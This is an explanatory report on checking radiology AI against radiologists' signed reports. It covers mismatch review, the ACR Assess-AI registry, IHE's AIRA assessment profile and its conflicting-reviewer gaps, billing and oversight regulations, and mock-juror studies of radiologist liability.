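Errors by the text software can cause much of the reviewing. At the NHS trust, 65 of the 109 nodule mismatches arose because the software didn't recognise the radiologist's wording for the nodule, such as "lesion". Without those mismatches, the ratio would have been about four to one.

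The number of reviews needed to find each miss also rises as the reports become more accurate. At the Stockholm hospital in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, a second radiologist rereads every head CT within a few days. The best of the three AI products raised 39 false alarms and found 17 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, which is about three reviews per miss. The second radiologist had missed only six of the bleeds this product found, so using it after the second reading would require seven or eight reviews per miss. Another product raised 94 false alarms and found three of the second radiologist's misses, which is about 32 reviews per miss.

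A high ratio doesn't always mean a lot of work. The Dutch reviewer spent an average of three seconds on each X-ray, so the 151 reviews took less than eight minutes. At that speed the reviewer may well have dismissed some real findings, and nobody rechecked the 5,242 dismissed cases. The reviewer also worked for Oxipit, which sells the software, and had no access to earlier images. The hospitals' radiologists then rejected 12 of the 47 findings the reviewer sent them, three because the finding was already known and had not changed.

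The check seems to help most with findings the radiologist wasn't looking for. Radiologists missed 10 of the 22 known embolisms (45%) on the heart scans, but only 60 of 717 (8%) on the scans for suspected embolism.

Mismatches where only the report mentions the finding deserve a review too. They usually mean that the AI missed something, but on the scans for suspected embolism, 9 of the 32 mismatches of this type were false positives by the radiologist. Those patients may have been taking blood thinners they didn't need.

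### The signed report as a yardstick

Hospitals and researchers also use this comparison to grade the AI, treating the signed report as the correct answer, but the report can be wrong. In *Incidental pulmonary embolism in abdominal CT*, the AI flagged seven suspected embolisms that the reports didn't mention, and a review of the images showed that three were real. The review put the share of the AI's flags that were correct at 92%, compared with 87% if all seven are counted as false alarms.

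The silent trial in *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* has the same problem. The researchers selected 11 mismatches in which the patient had also had a CT scan. The scans confirmed some fractures that were missing from the reports, so some of the AI's 1,357 "false positives" were correct.

When radiologists can see the AI result, their agreement with it can overstate the AI's accuracy. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and is right about 80 of them. Radiologists who read perfectly without seeing the flags would agree with 80. If they see the flags and accept half of the false ones, agreement rises to 90%, although the AI is no more accurate and ten patients now have a wrong diagnosis.

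Reports change once AI is in use. In *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, the share of scans with a reported incidental embolism rose from 0.35% to 0.63% after a hospital introduced AI. Most of the increase may be embolisms that radiologists used to miss, but agreement between the AI and the reports can't establish that. A hospital can get a cleaner baseline by running the AI for a few months before anyone sees its results.

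The software in that study also failed to analyse 21.3% of eligible scans. The algorithm's sensitivity was 65.6% on the scans it analysed, but sensitivity across all eligible scans was 60.0%, which is closer to what patients get.

### Cases that both readers missed

Reviewing only mismatches doesn't reveal the cases that the radiologist and the AI both missed. Capture–recapture, the method ecologists use to estimate how many animals escaped two rounds of trapping, gives a rough estimate of how many such cases there are.

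On the scans for suspected embolism, the radiologist and the AI both found 634 embolisms, the AI alone found another 60, and the radiologist alone found another 23. So among the embolisms the radiologist found, the AI missed 23 for every 634 it found. If the AI's errors were independent of the radiologist's, the same ratio would hold among the embolisms the radiologist missed. The AI found 60 of those, so both would have missed about 60 × 23 ÷ 634, or two.

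*Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* reports 205 bleeds found by both the AI and the radiologist, 29 found only by the AI and 33 found only by the radiologist. The same calculation gives about five that both missed. The real numbers are probably higher, because human and AI errors tend to overlap.

Comparing AI results with signed reports gives a hospital only a minimum count of the findings its radiologists missed, because the comparison can't count misses that the AI didn't flag. Bhatia and colleagues report that their radiologists missed far fewer findings than the 3% to 5% often estimated, but the AI's default setting for nodules had a sensitivity of just 50%. The true number of missed nodules could therefore be at least twice what their audit found.

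### Errors in reading the report

Errors by the text software do most damage when the disease is rare, as Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, showed by simulation. Suppose 1,000 patients have a scan, 100 have the disease, and both the AI and the radiologists are always right. If the text software wrongly extracts the disease from 10% of the 900 healthy patients' reports, it creates 90 false cases. The AI correctly calls all 90 negative, but the comparison counts them as misses. Its sensitivity then appears to be 100 out of 190, or 53%, instead of 100%. (The paper's abstract gives 53% for an error rate of 5%, but the results section and the arithmetic both give 10%.)

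Even a much lower error rate can matter when the finding is rare. In the rib fracture trial, a check of the text software showed that it had found a fracture in 2 of 94 reports that described none. Two errors are too few to give a firm rate. But fewer than 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture, so if the 2% rate held, there would be about three false fractures for every four real ones.

Language models can read reports more accurately. In *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (2025), Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to read head CT reports from 37 US radiology practices. When radiologists checked 200 cases, all of the model's positive answers and 98.8% of its negative ones were correct. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's labels with the existing ones in a public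 set of chest CT reports. Radiologists reviewed 97 of the disagreements and sided with the model in 72.

It helps to know whether a mismatch comes from the text or the scan, because checking the text is quicker. Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, tested whether a language model's uncertainty could help tell the two apart. The model extracted the degree of narrowing in each heart artery from CT reports and got 10.2% of the arteries wrong. It tended to be less certain about those, as measured by the gap in probability between its two most likely answers.

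The same confidence measure did little to predict whether a later angiogram, a more reliable test, would contradict the CT report. The angiogram contradicted the extracted CT result for 42 arteries, but the model had extracted 38 of those results correctly. A hospital could therefore have someone check low-confidence extractions against the report text before sending the scan to a radiologist. High confidence shows only that the report was easy to read, and the radiologist may still have been wrong.

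### The Assess-AI registry

The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs this kind of comparison nationally through Assess-AI, which it launched in November 2024 and describes as the first quality registry for AI (ACR, 2024). Hospitals submit AI results, the text of the reports, and details of the scans and patients. A language model then extracts the finding from each report. For example, it might be prompted to answer only "positive" or "negative" to whether the radiologist reports bleeding in the head (ACR, *Assess-AI FAQs*). ACR calls the extracted finding "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it. Each hospital can see how often its AI agrees with its reports and how that compares with the national rate.

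ACR's 2026 list of findings that the registry covers includes pulmonary embolism and pneumothorax, but doesn't mention pneumonia.

The registry accepts only reports with final status. Bialecki (2024), in *Assess-AI Ingest Specification*, adds that it processes the first report it receives for an examination and ignores duplicates. Final reports are sensible for monitoring an AI because they are usually more accurate than preliminary ones, but they leave out the readings that doctors act on overnight. Suppose the AI flags an embolism at midnight but the resident misses it, and the attending reports it at 8 a.m. The registry records that the AI and the report agree, but not that the patient went untreated for eight hours. It also does not show the opposite case, described earlier, in which a resident accepts a false flag overnight and the attending corrects it in the morning.

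The registry therefore can't show whether AI makes overnight care better or worse. To find out, a hospital has to keep the timestamped preliminary reads and compare them with both the AI results and the final reports.

Addenda may be missing too. If a hospital sends a corrected report after the original, the rule on duplicates seems to exclude it. If the AI caught a bleed that the radiologist missed and later added in a correction, the case would still count as a disagreement, making the AI look less accurate than it was.

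The required data also don't include whether the radiologist saw the AI result before signing, so a high agreement rate could come from radiologists deferring to the AI rather than from the AI being accurate.

According to the *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (Stjepanovic, 2025), the agreement figures are updated monthly, and the hospital has to link the anonymised records back to its patients itself. Monthly updates are frequent enough to show that an AI has got worse after a software update, but too slow to help most patients with a missed bleed. A hospital that wants to catch misses in time needs to run its own comparison of AI results with signed reports.

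### How late a finding can surface

A local comparison can start as soon as the radiologist signs the report. In the rib fracture trial, the AI took seconds and the report took hours, so the AI result was normally ready first. After signing, most of the delay comes from waiting for a reviewer, and the acceptable delay depends on the finding.

A missed lung nodule can usually wait a few days for review, because the next step is often another scan weeks or months later. Of the 35 misses that Topff and colleagues confirmed, 25 were nodules, including one that proved to be a metastasis of ovarian cancer. Weekly review would have been soon enough for these, but not for the six pneumothoraxes or the four consolidations (dense areas of lung that may be pneumonia). Same-day review would be reasonable for possible pneumonia, and review within an hour, including at night, for a possible bleed or embolism.

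Flagging a blocked brain artery even an hour after the report is signed is too late, so the AI result has to reach someone earlier. When a radiologist is about to sign, the software can show an alert first, as it did for mammograms in the PRAIM study.

The department also has to name the people who will act. A reviewer who didn't sign the report is less likely to defend it. A vendor's reviewer can shorten the list, but a hospital radiologist should make the final decision and see that an addendum goes out. The phone call should go to the doctor currently responsible for the patient, who may not be the one who ordered the scan. If the patient has gone home, the emergency department can phone them, as it did in Melbourne. For a nodule, the radiologist may need to reach a family doctor or lung clinic and confirm that they will arrange follow-up.

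A silent trial needs the same plan, because it can uncover missed findings in current patients. The rib fracture researchers withheld all AI results from the treating doctors, including the mismatches. Bhatia and colleagues also used anonymised scans, but the hospital kept a key so that it could identify a patient and tell their doctors about a serious miss. Keeping a key is safer for patients. A known mismatch may also have legal consequences, so a hospital should decide how to handle mismatches before the trial starts.

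## Storing both readings so that one is clearly current

A hospital has to keep every reading so that it can compare them later, but it also has to make clear which one is current, because a doctor who opens the patient's record wants one answer. This is hard because AI results and radiologists' reports are usually stored in different systems, which label their contents differently.

### Where the readings are

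The image archive holds X-rays and scans in a standard format called DICOM. A file in this format, known as a DICOM object, can also hold other kinds of data, so AI software can store its findings in the archive as a "structured report" (a coded list of findings and measurements), outlines of areas on the image, a screenshot or a PDF.

Imaging departments have mostly used DICOM structured reports for measurements, radiation doses and the output of detection software, according to IHE's *Imaging Diagnostic Report*, a draft profile for radiology reports. Despite the name, a structured report is rarely the report that the radiologist signs. Structured reports weren't used more widely partly because the systems doctors use outside the imaging department couldn't display them.

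The signed report goes to the health record instead, usually in a format from the standards body Health Level Seven (HL7). HL7's older messages, still very common in the early 2020s, carry the report as text. Its newer standard, FHIR, can also carry coded findings that other software can process.

An AI finding of pneumonia may therefore be a coded entry in the archive, while the radiologist's "no pneumonia" is a sentence in the health record. Neither system necessarily links to the other. IHE's committee has discussed keeping some of this separation by storing the AI data behind a conclusion with the images and leaving it out of the report. That would keep reports readable, but the health record alone wouldn't show what the AI found.

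### What a report's status leaves out

HL7's *Diagnostic Report Status* lists 11 statuses for a FHIR report. Three of them cover reports that are registered but empty, cancelled or of unknown status. The other eight are:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Partial | An early report that may be incomplete or unverified |
| Preliminary | Verified early results, with others not yet final |
| Modified | Changed before it became final |
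| Final | Complete and verified by an authorised person |
| Amended | Changed after it became final |
| Corrected | Amended to fix an error |
| Appended | Amended by adding content, with the existing content unchanged |
| Entered in error | Withdrawn, because it should never have existed |

None of the 11 report statuses refers to AI. A report of a normal chest is "final" whether the hospital has no AI, the AI agreed, the radiologist saw the AI's finding of pneumonia and dismissed it, or that finding never reached the radiologist.

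"Preliminary" has a narrower meaning in HL7's list than in everyday hospital use. It requires verified results, so it fits a resident's overnight read but not an AI draft that nobody has checked. "Partial" would describe that draft more accurately. HL7's older messages also have a code for results that are stored but not yet verified. Neither label shows that the text came from software.

Once the final report is out, hospitals typically remove the preliminary report from the record or restrict access to it, according to IHE. They always keep the original final report when someone adds an addendum. The reading that doctors acted on overnight may therefore be the hardest to find later, although ACR wants hospitals to archive a copy.

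DICOM structured reports have separate labels for whether a report is complete, whether it is verified and whether it is preliminary or final. A complete report can still be preliminary, for example while a laboratory result is pending (DICOM, 2022). "Verified" means a named person is accountable for the content.

The 2013 edition of DICOM's *SR Document Modules* also gives precedence to the version of a structured report that is marked final and verified and has the most recent verification time. This rule can rank two versions in the archive, but it can't rank either against the radiologist's text in the health record.

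### IHE's profiles for AI results

IHE's 2021 white paper was about how hospitals should combine human and AI results, and IHE has since developed profiles for parts of the problem. AI Workflow for Imaging (AIW-I) covers how a hospital's systems request an AI analysis and learn whether it succeeded, which helps them tell a failed analysis from a normal result. IHE's *AI Results* (AIR) describes how the AI software stores its findings with the images, and how other systems retrieve and display them.

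A third profile records what a reviewer decided about each finding. It grew out of a four-day test event in Trieste in 2024, where 15 people from nine organisations connected eight systems to try out AI in reporting chest and head scans. Kämmerer (2025) reports that the participants saw a need for a standard way to pass on assessed findings, both for patient care and for monitoring the AI. Kämmerer, Schroeder and colleagues proposed the profile in July 2024 in *AI Result Approval for Imaging (AIRAI)*.

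IHE released it for trial use in June 2025 under a slightly different name, *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025). "Assessment" is the better word because a reviewer may reject what the AI found.

### One review, step by step

Suppose an AI system reports three findings on a chest X-ray: a pneumonia, a pleural effusion and a lung nodule. The radiologist agrees about the pneumonia, redraws the outline of the effusion, and rejects the nodule because it is only the shadow of a nipple. The radiologist also sees a rib fracture that the AI missed. (The pattern of decisions is IHE's own example, but the clinical details are invented.)

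When the radiologist saves these decisions, the reviewing software does three things:

1. It creates a replacement for the AI's original object, containing only the confirmed findings, which are those the radiologist accepted, modified or added.
2. It creates a status object, which lists the decision on every finding, including the rejected one.
3. It sends the archive a rejection note, which tells the archive to hide the original.

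| Finding | Decision | In the replacement? | Version the status object refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Accepted | Yes | Replacement |
| Pleural effusion | Modified | Yes, with the new outline | Replacement |
| Nodule | Rejected | No | Original |
| Rib fracture | Added | Yes | Replacement |

A ward doctor who opens the X-ray now sees the pneumonia, the corrected effusion and the fracture. The nodule finding is hidden but still stored in the archive, which leaves hidden objects out of ordinary searches. The hospital can give selected users, such as auditors, access to these objects through a separate connection. These users can follow the status object back to the original and see what the AI first reported.

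The software replaces a structured report even if the radiologist accepts everything, because the new copy has to carry the "verified" mark. The archive then hides the original under the label "Rejected for Quality Reasons", with a modifier showing that the rejection came from an assessment. An auditor who counted hidden objects as AI errors would count many correct results too. The radiologist's decisions are recorded in the status objects.

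The reviewer can also mark a finding "unable to assess", or leave it "unassessed". A confirmed finding also gets one of two labels, "clinically relevant" or "relevant for Q/A analysis". The second label suits a finding that is correct but not worth reporting, such as an old scar. It keeps the finding available for measuring the AI's accuracy.

This works only if the AI's output gives each finding its own identifier. DICOM doesn't require that for every type of object, and a screenshot or PDF can't provide it. If the AI delivers the pneumonia and the nodule in one screenshot, the radiologist has to accept or reject both together. A hospital that wants a decision on each finding should check that the output includes these identifiers before it buys the AI.

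### Who answers for the result

Several people or programs may take part in an assessment, but IHE requires one assessor to be responsible for the outcome. In a structured report, the verifier's name applies to every finding in a replacement report, including findings that someone else accepted earlier. Suppose a resident accepts findings of pneumonia and effusion overnight. In the morning, the attending opens the resident's version and changes only the effusion finding. The new version names the attending as verifier of both findings, so the attending is now responsible for the pneumonia finding too, whether or not they reviewed it.

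If people assess the same result one after another, the latest verifier replaces the earlier one. This works in the usual teaching-hospital workflow, where the attending reads last, but the rule depends on order, not seniority. If a resident later reopens the X-ray to tidy up an outline, the resident becomes the verifier of everything on it, including the attending's corrections. To prevent this, the hospital has to restrict who can reassess a result after an attending has verified it.

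A program can assess findings too, but as of June 2025 only a human could verify a structured report under DICOM. IHE expected machine verification to become acceptable later, when AI is more mature and the law allows it. Until then, a program has to mark its output "unverified". An AI result that nobody has looked at may also be marked "unverified", so a viewer needs the status object to distinguish it from a result that a program has assessed.

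This causes a problem if a program runs after the radiologist, which is one of the workflows IHE describes. The program might, for example, check the AI's findings against the signed report, as in the comparisons described earlier. Under the rules as written, it would store a new copy of the structured report marked "unverified" and hide the copy the radiologist had verified, so the current version would show no human approval. A hospital can avoid this by having the program send its results to a monitoring log instead of replacing anything in the archive.

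### Two reviewers who start from the same version

The profile works well if each reviewer starts from the previous reviewer's version, but in a busy department two people may open the same X-ray at once. Suppose the AI's structured report contains a single finding, pneumonia. A resident opens the report at 7:00 and an attending opens it at 7:05, neither knowing that the other is working on it. The resident agrees with the AI, but the attending thinks the shadow is a partly collapsed piece of lung and rejects the finding.

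If the attending saves first, at 7:08, the software creates a status object marked "rejected" and hides the AI's original. It doesn't create a replacement, because no confirmed findings are left. When the resident saves at 7:12, the resident's software still has the original open, so it creates a replacement that lists the resident as verifier and again displays the pneumonia that the attending rejected four minutes earlier.

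Saving in the opposite order doesn't help. The resident's replacement is already in the archive when the attending saves, but the attending's software has a record of only the original, so it hides the original a second time and leaves the resident's replacement visible.

| | Attending saves first | Resident saves first |
|---|---|---|
| Latest verifier | Resident | Attending |
| Object the attending's rejection hides | AI's original | AI's original |
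| What a ward doctor sees in the archive | Pneumonia, verified by the resident | Pneumonia, verified by the resident |

In both cases the archive also contains two status objects, one marked "accepted" and one marked "rejected". Both refer to the AI's original but not to each other. The attending signs a final report of "no pneumonia", which goes to the health record and contradicts the archive.

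IHE points out that an assessment can refer only to objects that existed when it began, but doesn't specify what should happen when two assessments conflict or arrive at the same time.

The most direct remedy is for the reviewing software to check, just before saving, whether anyone has assessed the same original since the reviewer opened it. If so, it stops and shows the newer assessment. The resident would then see the attending's rejection and could drop the pneumonia or phone the attending. IHE defines the queries this check needs but doesn't require software to perform the check. Two people could still save within the same second, and only the archive could prevent that, by refusing the later save.

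Another option is to mark the resident's assessment "preliminary" and the attending's "final". Under DICOM's rule for the prevailing version, the attending's status object would then take precedence whatever the order. But the mark is optional, and IHE leaves its use to software makers. It also wouldn't be enough in this example, because the attending's rejection left no replacement object. A viewer that displays only the latest visible findings would still show the resident's finding of pneumonia, so the viewer has to read the status objects too.

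The hospital could also prevent the attending from opening the AI result until the resident has saved. The attending would then start from the resident's version, and rejecting the pneumonia finding would hide it properly. But the attending would see the resident's decision first and might anchor on it.

This is a particular problem for blinded reading because both readers have to start from the same version. Every blinded double read of an AI result therefore creates the conflict that the profile leaves unresolved. A screening programme would do better to hold both assessments in its reading software until arbitration is over, and then store one agreed result in the archive. IHE provides the label "Multiple Human Assessments" to show that the decision rests on more than one person's review. The separate readings should stay in the reading software's log, because audits of the readers depend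 on them.

### Findings that nobody has assessed

A radiologist writing a report doesn't have to judge every AI finding. Suppose the AI marks a pneumonia and two small nodules, and the radiologist accepts the pneumonia and ignores the nodules. IHE's rules are inconsistent about what happens to the nodules. The section on encoding excludes unassessed findings from the replacement by default, although a hospital can configure the software to include them. But the section on reviewing software requires it to remove only rejected or modified findings and keep the rest.

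The difference matters to patients. If the software leaves the nodules out, they disappear from the ward doctor's screen as if the radiologist had rejected them, when perhaps nobody looked at them. If it keeps them in, they appear in an object marked "verified" even though the radiologist never judged them. Neither is good, so a hospital should find out which its software does. It would be safer to require the radiologist to decide on every finding that could change treatment before the report can go out.

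IHE has a different rule for unmarked findings when the purpose of the review is to monitor the AI. Reviewers have to record every error, and any finding they don't mark counts as accepted. If a hospital applied this rule to reviews that radiologists made while reporting, every finding they ignored would count as accepted, and the AI would look more accurate than it was.

The profile also contains formulas for raising an alarm when an AI gets worse, which need care. The "prevalence of correct results" is the number of accepted findings divided by the number accepted or modified. This leaves out rejected findings, so an AI with 50 accepted findings, 50 rejected and none modified would score 100%. The "prevalence of incorrect results" adds up the rejected, modified and added findings and divides by the same number. In the earlier example with the nipple shadow, that is 3 divided by 2, or 150%.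 The share of the AI's findings that the radiologist accepted or modified is more informative, and in that example it is two out of three.

The hospital also has to decide who may see a result that no one has assessed yet. IHE notes that the law may limit access, citing as an example the EU AI Act's requirement that only trained people use AI systems. It suggests that a hospital might hide unassessed results from everyone outside the department that took the images, with possible exceptions for emergencies, but leaves the decision to each hospital.

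Hiding unassessed AI results would prevent a ward doctor from treating a false alarm as a diagnosis. But it would also rule out workflows such as stroke alerts and the Singapore clinic's, in which doctors respond to an AI result before a radiologist has read the image. In those settings, the hospital could label the result "AI result, not yet reviewed", for example, and show it only to staff who know how the software tends to fail.

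### What counts as accepting a finding

IHE doesn't define when a reviewer should accept a finding, or what makes one clinically relevant. This hardly matters for a clear-cut fracture, but it matters more for pneumonia, which radiologists often disagree about. If the AI marks a faint shadow as pneumonia and three radiologists all think pneumonia is possible but unlikely, one might accept the finding, another might reject it and the third might choose "unable to assess". By default, the finding would stay on the ward doctor's screen only if the radiologist reviewing it accepted it.

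Radiologists may also differ in when they correct an outline. One may redraw an effusion outline that is a few millimetres too large, while another may accept it. The first radiologist's AI results will then show many more modifications, even though the software performed equally well for both. A department that wants to compare its figures between radiologists or over time needs a written standard, such as correcting an outline only if the difference would affect treatment.

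IHE also left open whether rejections need degrees of severity. A rejected nipple shadow and a rejected pneumothorax look the same in the figures, though a false pneumothorax could lead someone to put in a chest drain. A hospital that wants to track dangerous errors has to record severity elsewhere.

The profile doesn't cover the radiologist's report. If the radiologist issues an addendum reporting a pneumonia that they first dismissed, the archive still records the AI's pneumonia finding as rejected until somebody reopens the assessment, retrieves the hidden original and accepts the finding. Likewise, changing the assessed findings in the archive doesn't correct a signed report. The simplest safeguard is to make both changes part of one task, so that a radiologist who issues an addendum is prompted to reassess the AI result.

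### How far hospitals can rely on it

AIRA is still a trial version, so IHE invites companies to build and test it and may amend it. In August 2026, IHE's *Radiology (RAD) Domain* still listed the June 2025 version. IHE described AIRA as "Too New" to move forward when its radiology committee reviewed its trial profiles in February 2026. AIR was further along, since 13 vendors had tested it between 2022 and 2025. AIW-I dates from 2020, but the committee wanted more experience with it before promoting it.

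IHE-Europe's *From Vienna to Brussels* announced AIRA as one of the new profiles that companies could test at a European event in Brussels in March 2026. The announcement doesn't show how many companies took part or whether their systems worked together. Even a product that passed would cover only one part of the workflow, because AIRA is one of seven IHE profiles for AI-supported reporting that Kämmerer (2026) lists in *IHE AI Profiles for Radiology and Integration into Radiology Reports*.

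A revision that settles conflicting assessments doesn't seem close. *IHE Radiology Planning Committee Profile Selection 2025* names the two projects the committee chose for 2025–2026, and neither is an update of AIRA. One is the second phase of the Imaging Diagnostic Report, the draft profile for reports in FHIR. The draft covers how to label a report as preliminary, final or an addendum, but leaves fuller integration of AI results and the workflow between residents, attendings and over-readers to later work. As of July 2026, IHE did not yet recommend it for production use.

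IHE also plans to move AIRA's codes into the DICOM standard before it finalises the profile. A hospital that adopts AIRA now should therefore expect to update its software, and should make sure the new version can still read previously stored assessments.

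## Who is responsible when the readings differ

The archive may list one doctor as the verifier of an AI finding, while a second doctor signed the report and a third treated the patient. If the patient comes to harm, all three may have to explain what they did. Rules on signing and payment settle some questions of responsibility in advance, but they differ between countries, and many date from before hospitals used AI.

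### What an attending's signature covers

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. In teaching hospitals, its regulation on eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules, allows a physician's fee for reading a scan only if someone other than a resident performed or reviewed the reading. Outside metropolitan areas, Medicare may also pay if the resident reads the scan while the attending physician is present by live video.

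*Teaching Physician Services* (2011), instructions from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires more than a countersignature when a resident writes and signs the reading. The attending must state that they personally looked at both the image and the resident's reading, and must then agree with the reading or edit it. If only the attending signs, Medicare assumes that the attending read the image personally. UTHealth Houston's *Teaching Physician Attestations* gives its doctors a model sentence for a CT scan, in which the attending confirms that they reviewed the scan and the resident's interpretation and agree with the findings.

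The statement doesn't have to mention AI. An attending who agrees with a resident's reading at 8 a.m. confirms having looked at the image, but doesn't have to say whether either of them had seen an AI result first. The rules also set no deadline for the attending's review, so the resident's reading can determine treatment overnight.

AI drafts create a gap in these rules. CMS lets an attending use a macro, a command that inserts fixed text, as long as they add it personally in a secure system. But if the resident also uses only a macro, the record is insufficient, because one of them has to add information about the particular patient. An AI draft already contains such information, so a resident could sign it unedited, the attending could add a macro, and the record would look complete although neither doctor had written anything about the patient.

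The 2006 wording on macros doesn't address whether that would be acceptable. A hospital can protect itself by keeping the original draft and a log of the edits. If residents change nothing in 95% of drafts, their department should find out whether the drafts are very good or the residents aren't checking them.

### Which emergency reading Medicare pays for

When an emergency doctor and a radiologist both read an X-ray, Medicare generally pays for only one reading. Under CMS's *Medicare Claims Processing Manual* (2025), this should be the one that directly contributed to the patient's diagnosis and treatment. The companies that process the claims must not consider which reading the hospital calls "official" or treat the doctor's specialty as the main factor.

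The reading earns a separate fee only if it includes a full written report like one a specialist would write. A note such as "fx-tibia" (a broken shin bone) counts only as a review, which the fee for the emergency visit already covers.

Suppose an emergency doctor reads a chest X-ray on 1 January, treats the patient and sends them home, and a radiologist reports the image on 3 January. If only the radiologist bills, Medicare pays the radiologist. If the emergency doctor also wrote a full report and bills for it, Medicare should pay for that reading because it guided treatment, and treat the radiologist's as quality control for the hospital. If the radiologist has already been paid, the claims processor should recover the money. If both doctors had read the image on the same day, the radiologist could still qualify for payment by showing that the findings reached the emergency doctor, even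 by phone, in time to affect treatment.

Medicare can pay for both readings if the second one changes the diagnosis. In CMS's example, the emergency doctor correctly rules out pneumonia, but the radiologist later sees a possible tumour that needs more tests.

The CMS rule covers only X-rays and heart tracings in emergency rooms, so it doesn't apply to CT scans. That limit appears in the agency's answers to comments on the proposal, which the American College of Emergency Physicians reproduces in *CMS Final Rule on X-Ray/EKG Interpretations*. A reading by a radiologist working remotely counts if the treating doctor uses it.

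An older report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, which audits US health programmes, questioned the value of late rereads. In 158 of 356 sampled cases, radiologists had reread the X-ray at least a day after the patient left. None of these rereads changed the treatment, and no patient had to come back. But finding no such cases among 158 rules out only rates above about 2%. This is compatible with the result from the West Virginia hospital described earlier, where 1.6% of X-rays had an error that led to a phone call, a return visit or a serious risk.

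Medicare's approach is useful beyond billing because it separates the reading that guided treatment from the one that became official. A hospital investigating a harmful disagreement should likewise start with the reading that clinicians used.

AI drafts could also upset the arrangement between the two departments. An emergency doctor who now writes "no pneumonia" could use a draft to produce a full report within a minute and bill for it. The radiologist's later report would then serve as quality control, and it would be unpaid. CMS tells the two parties to agree on who bills, and they would be wise to do so before emergency doctors get access to AI drafts.

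### Recorded evaluation in the UK and human oversight in the EU

In the UK, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require the employer to ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of every patient exposure. This covers X-rays and CT scans, but not MRI or ultrasound, which don't use ionising radiation. The employer's procedures determine who may make the evaluation, and that person doesn't have to be a radiologist. An emergency doctor's line in the notes, which Medicare would treat as only a review, can therefore be the legally required evaluation in a British hospital.

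The regulations require a person to evaluate the image and record the evaluation, so an AI result in the archive isn't enough. But they don't determine which of two conflicting evaluations prevails. If the emergency doctor records "pneumonia" and the radiologist later reports a clear chest, the hospital has met its duty to record an evaluation, but it still needs its own rule for telling the patient's doctor about the disagreement.

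The EU's AI Act places duties on makers and users of "high-risk" AI, which includes most imaging AI that needs outside assessment as a medical device. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override an output. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority, and to keep any system logs they control for at least six months.

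As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that to August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the duties don't yet bind hospitals in December 2026, but a hospital signing a multi-year contract should check which date is in force.

The requirement for authority matters most when readings differ. If a hospital lets a junior doctor accept an AI finding alone but requires a senior's approval to reject one, the junior can't fully oversee the AI. The rule might still make sense for a suspected brain bleed at night. In that case, the hospital should name the senior as responsible for oversight, and the senior has to be reachable.

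### How mock jurors judged a missed finding

Following the rules on signing doesn't protect a radiologist from a claim of negligence. In the United States, a jury may decide whether the radiologist met the duty of care. Michael Bernstein, a Brown University psychologist who studies radiology, and his colleagues have run randomised experiments on how an AI result might affect that decision.

The first experiment recruited 1,334 US adults aged 18 to 89, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by an imaging AI company, describes the design. Each participant read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions, which differed in whether the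 radiologist had used AI and, if so, whether it had agreed with the radiologist.

Participants judged the radiologist most harshly when the AI had found what the radiologist missed, and AZmed reports that 72.9% of jurors found against the radiologist in such cases. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that a radiologist could be worse off missing something AI correctly finds than missing it without AI.

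*How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, 2026) reports that jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing a finding when the AI had also missed it than when the AI had flagged it. This difference could arise entirely because an AI that disagrees with the radiologist makes jurors more likely to find liability, so it doesn't by itself show that an AI that agrees makes them less likely to. Separating the two effects requires a comparison with radiologists who had no AI.

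AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors tended to judge a radiologist more severely when an AI had disagreed with the radiologist's reading, but that telling them the AI's error rates reduced this tendency. One such rate is the false discovery rate, the share of the AI's positive results that are wrong, which was about 76% for the rib fracture system described earlier. A juror who knows that about three in four flags are false, and not only that this one was right, can see why a radiologist might dismiss it.

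How reliable an AI seems to a jury can depend heavily on which error rate the lawyers present. The rib fracture system sounds reliable if the jury hears only its specificity. If the radiologist dismissed a finding the AI had flagged, the jury needs to know how often the AI's flags are wrong (its false discovery rate). If the AI and the radiologist both missed the disease, the jury needs to know how often the AI's negative results are wrong.

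### Reading once or twice

The second experiment tested whether it matters how the radiologist used the AI. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes 282 participants who read about a 50-year-old patient. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI result. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after seeing the AI result and reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

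Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist who read once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read twice. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If the two groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 11 to 33 percentage points.

The researchers didn't test why the second reading helped. Participants may have taken it as a sign of care, or as evidence that the radiologist was using their own judgement. Either way, the benefit in court would depend on proof that the first reading took place. A log with the time of each step will be more convincing than a radiologist's statement, two years later, that they always look before opening the AI result.

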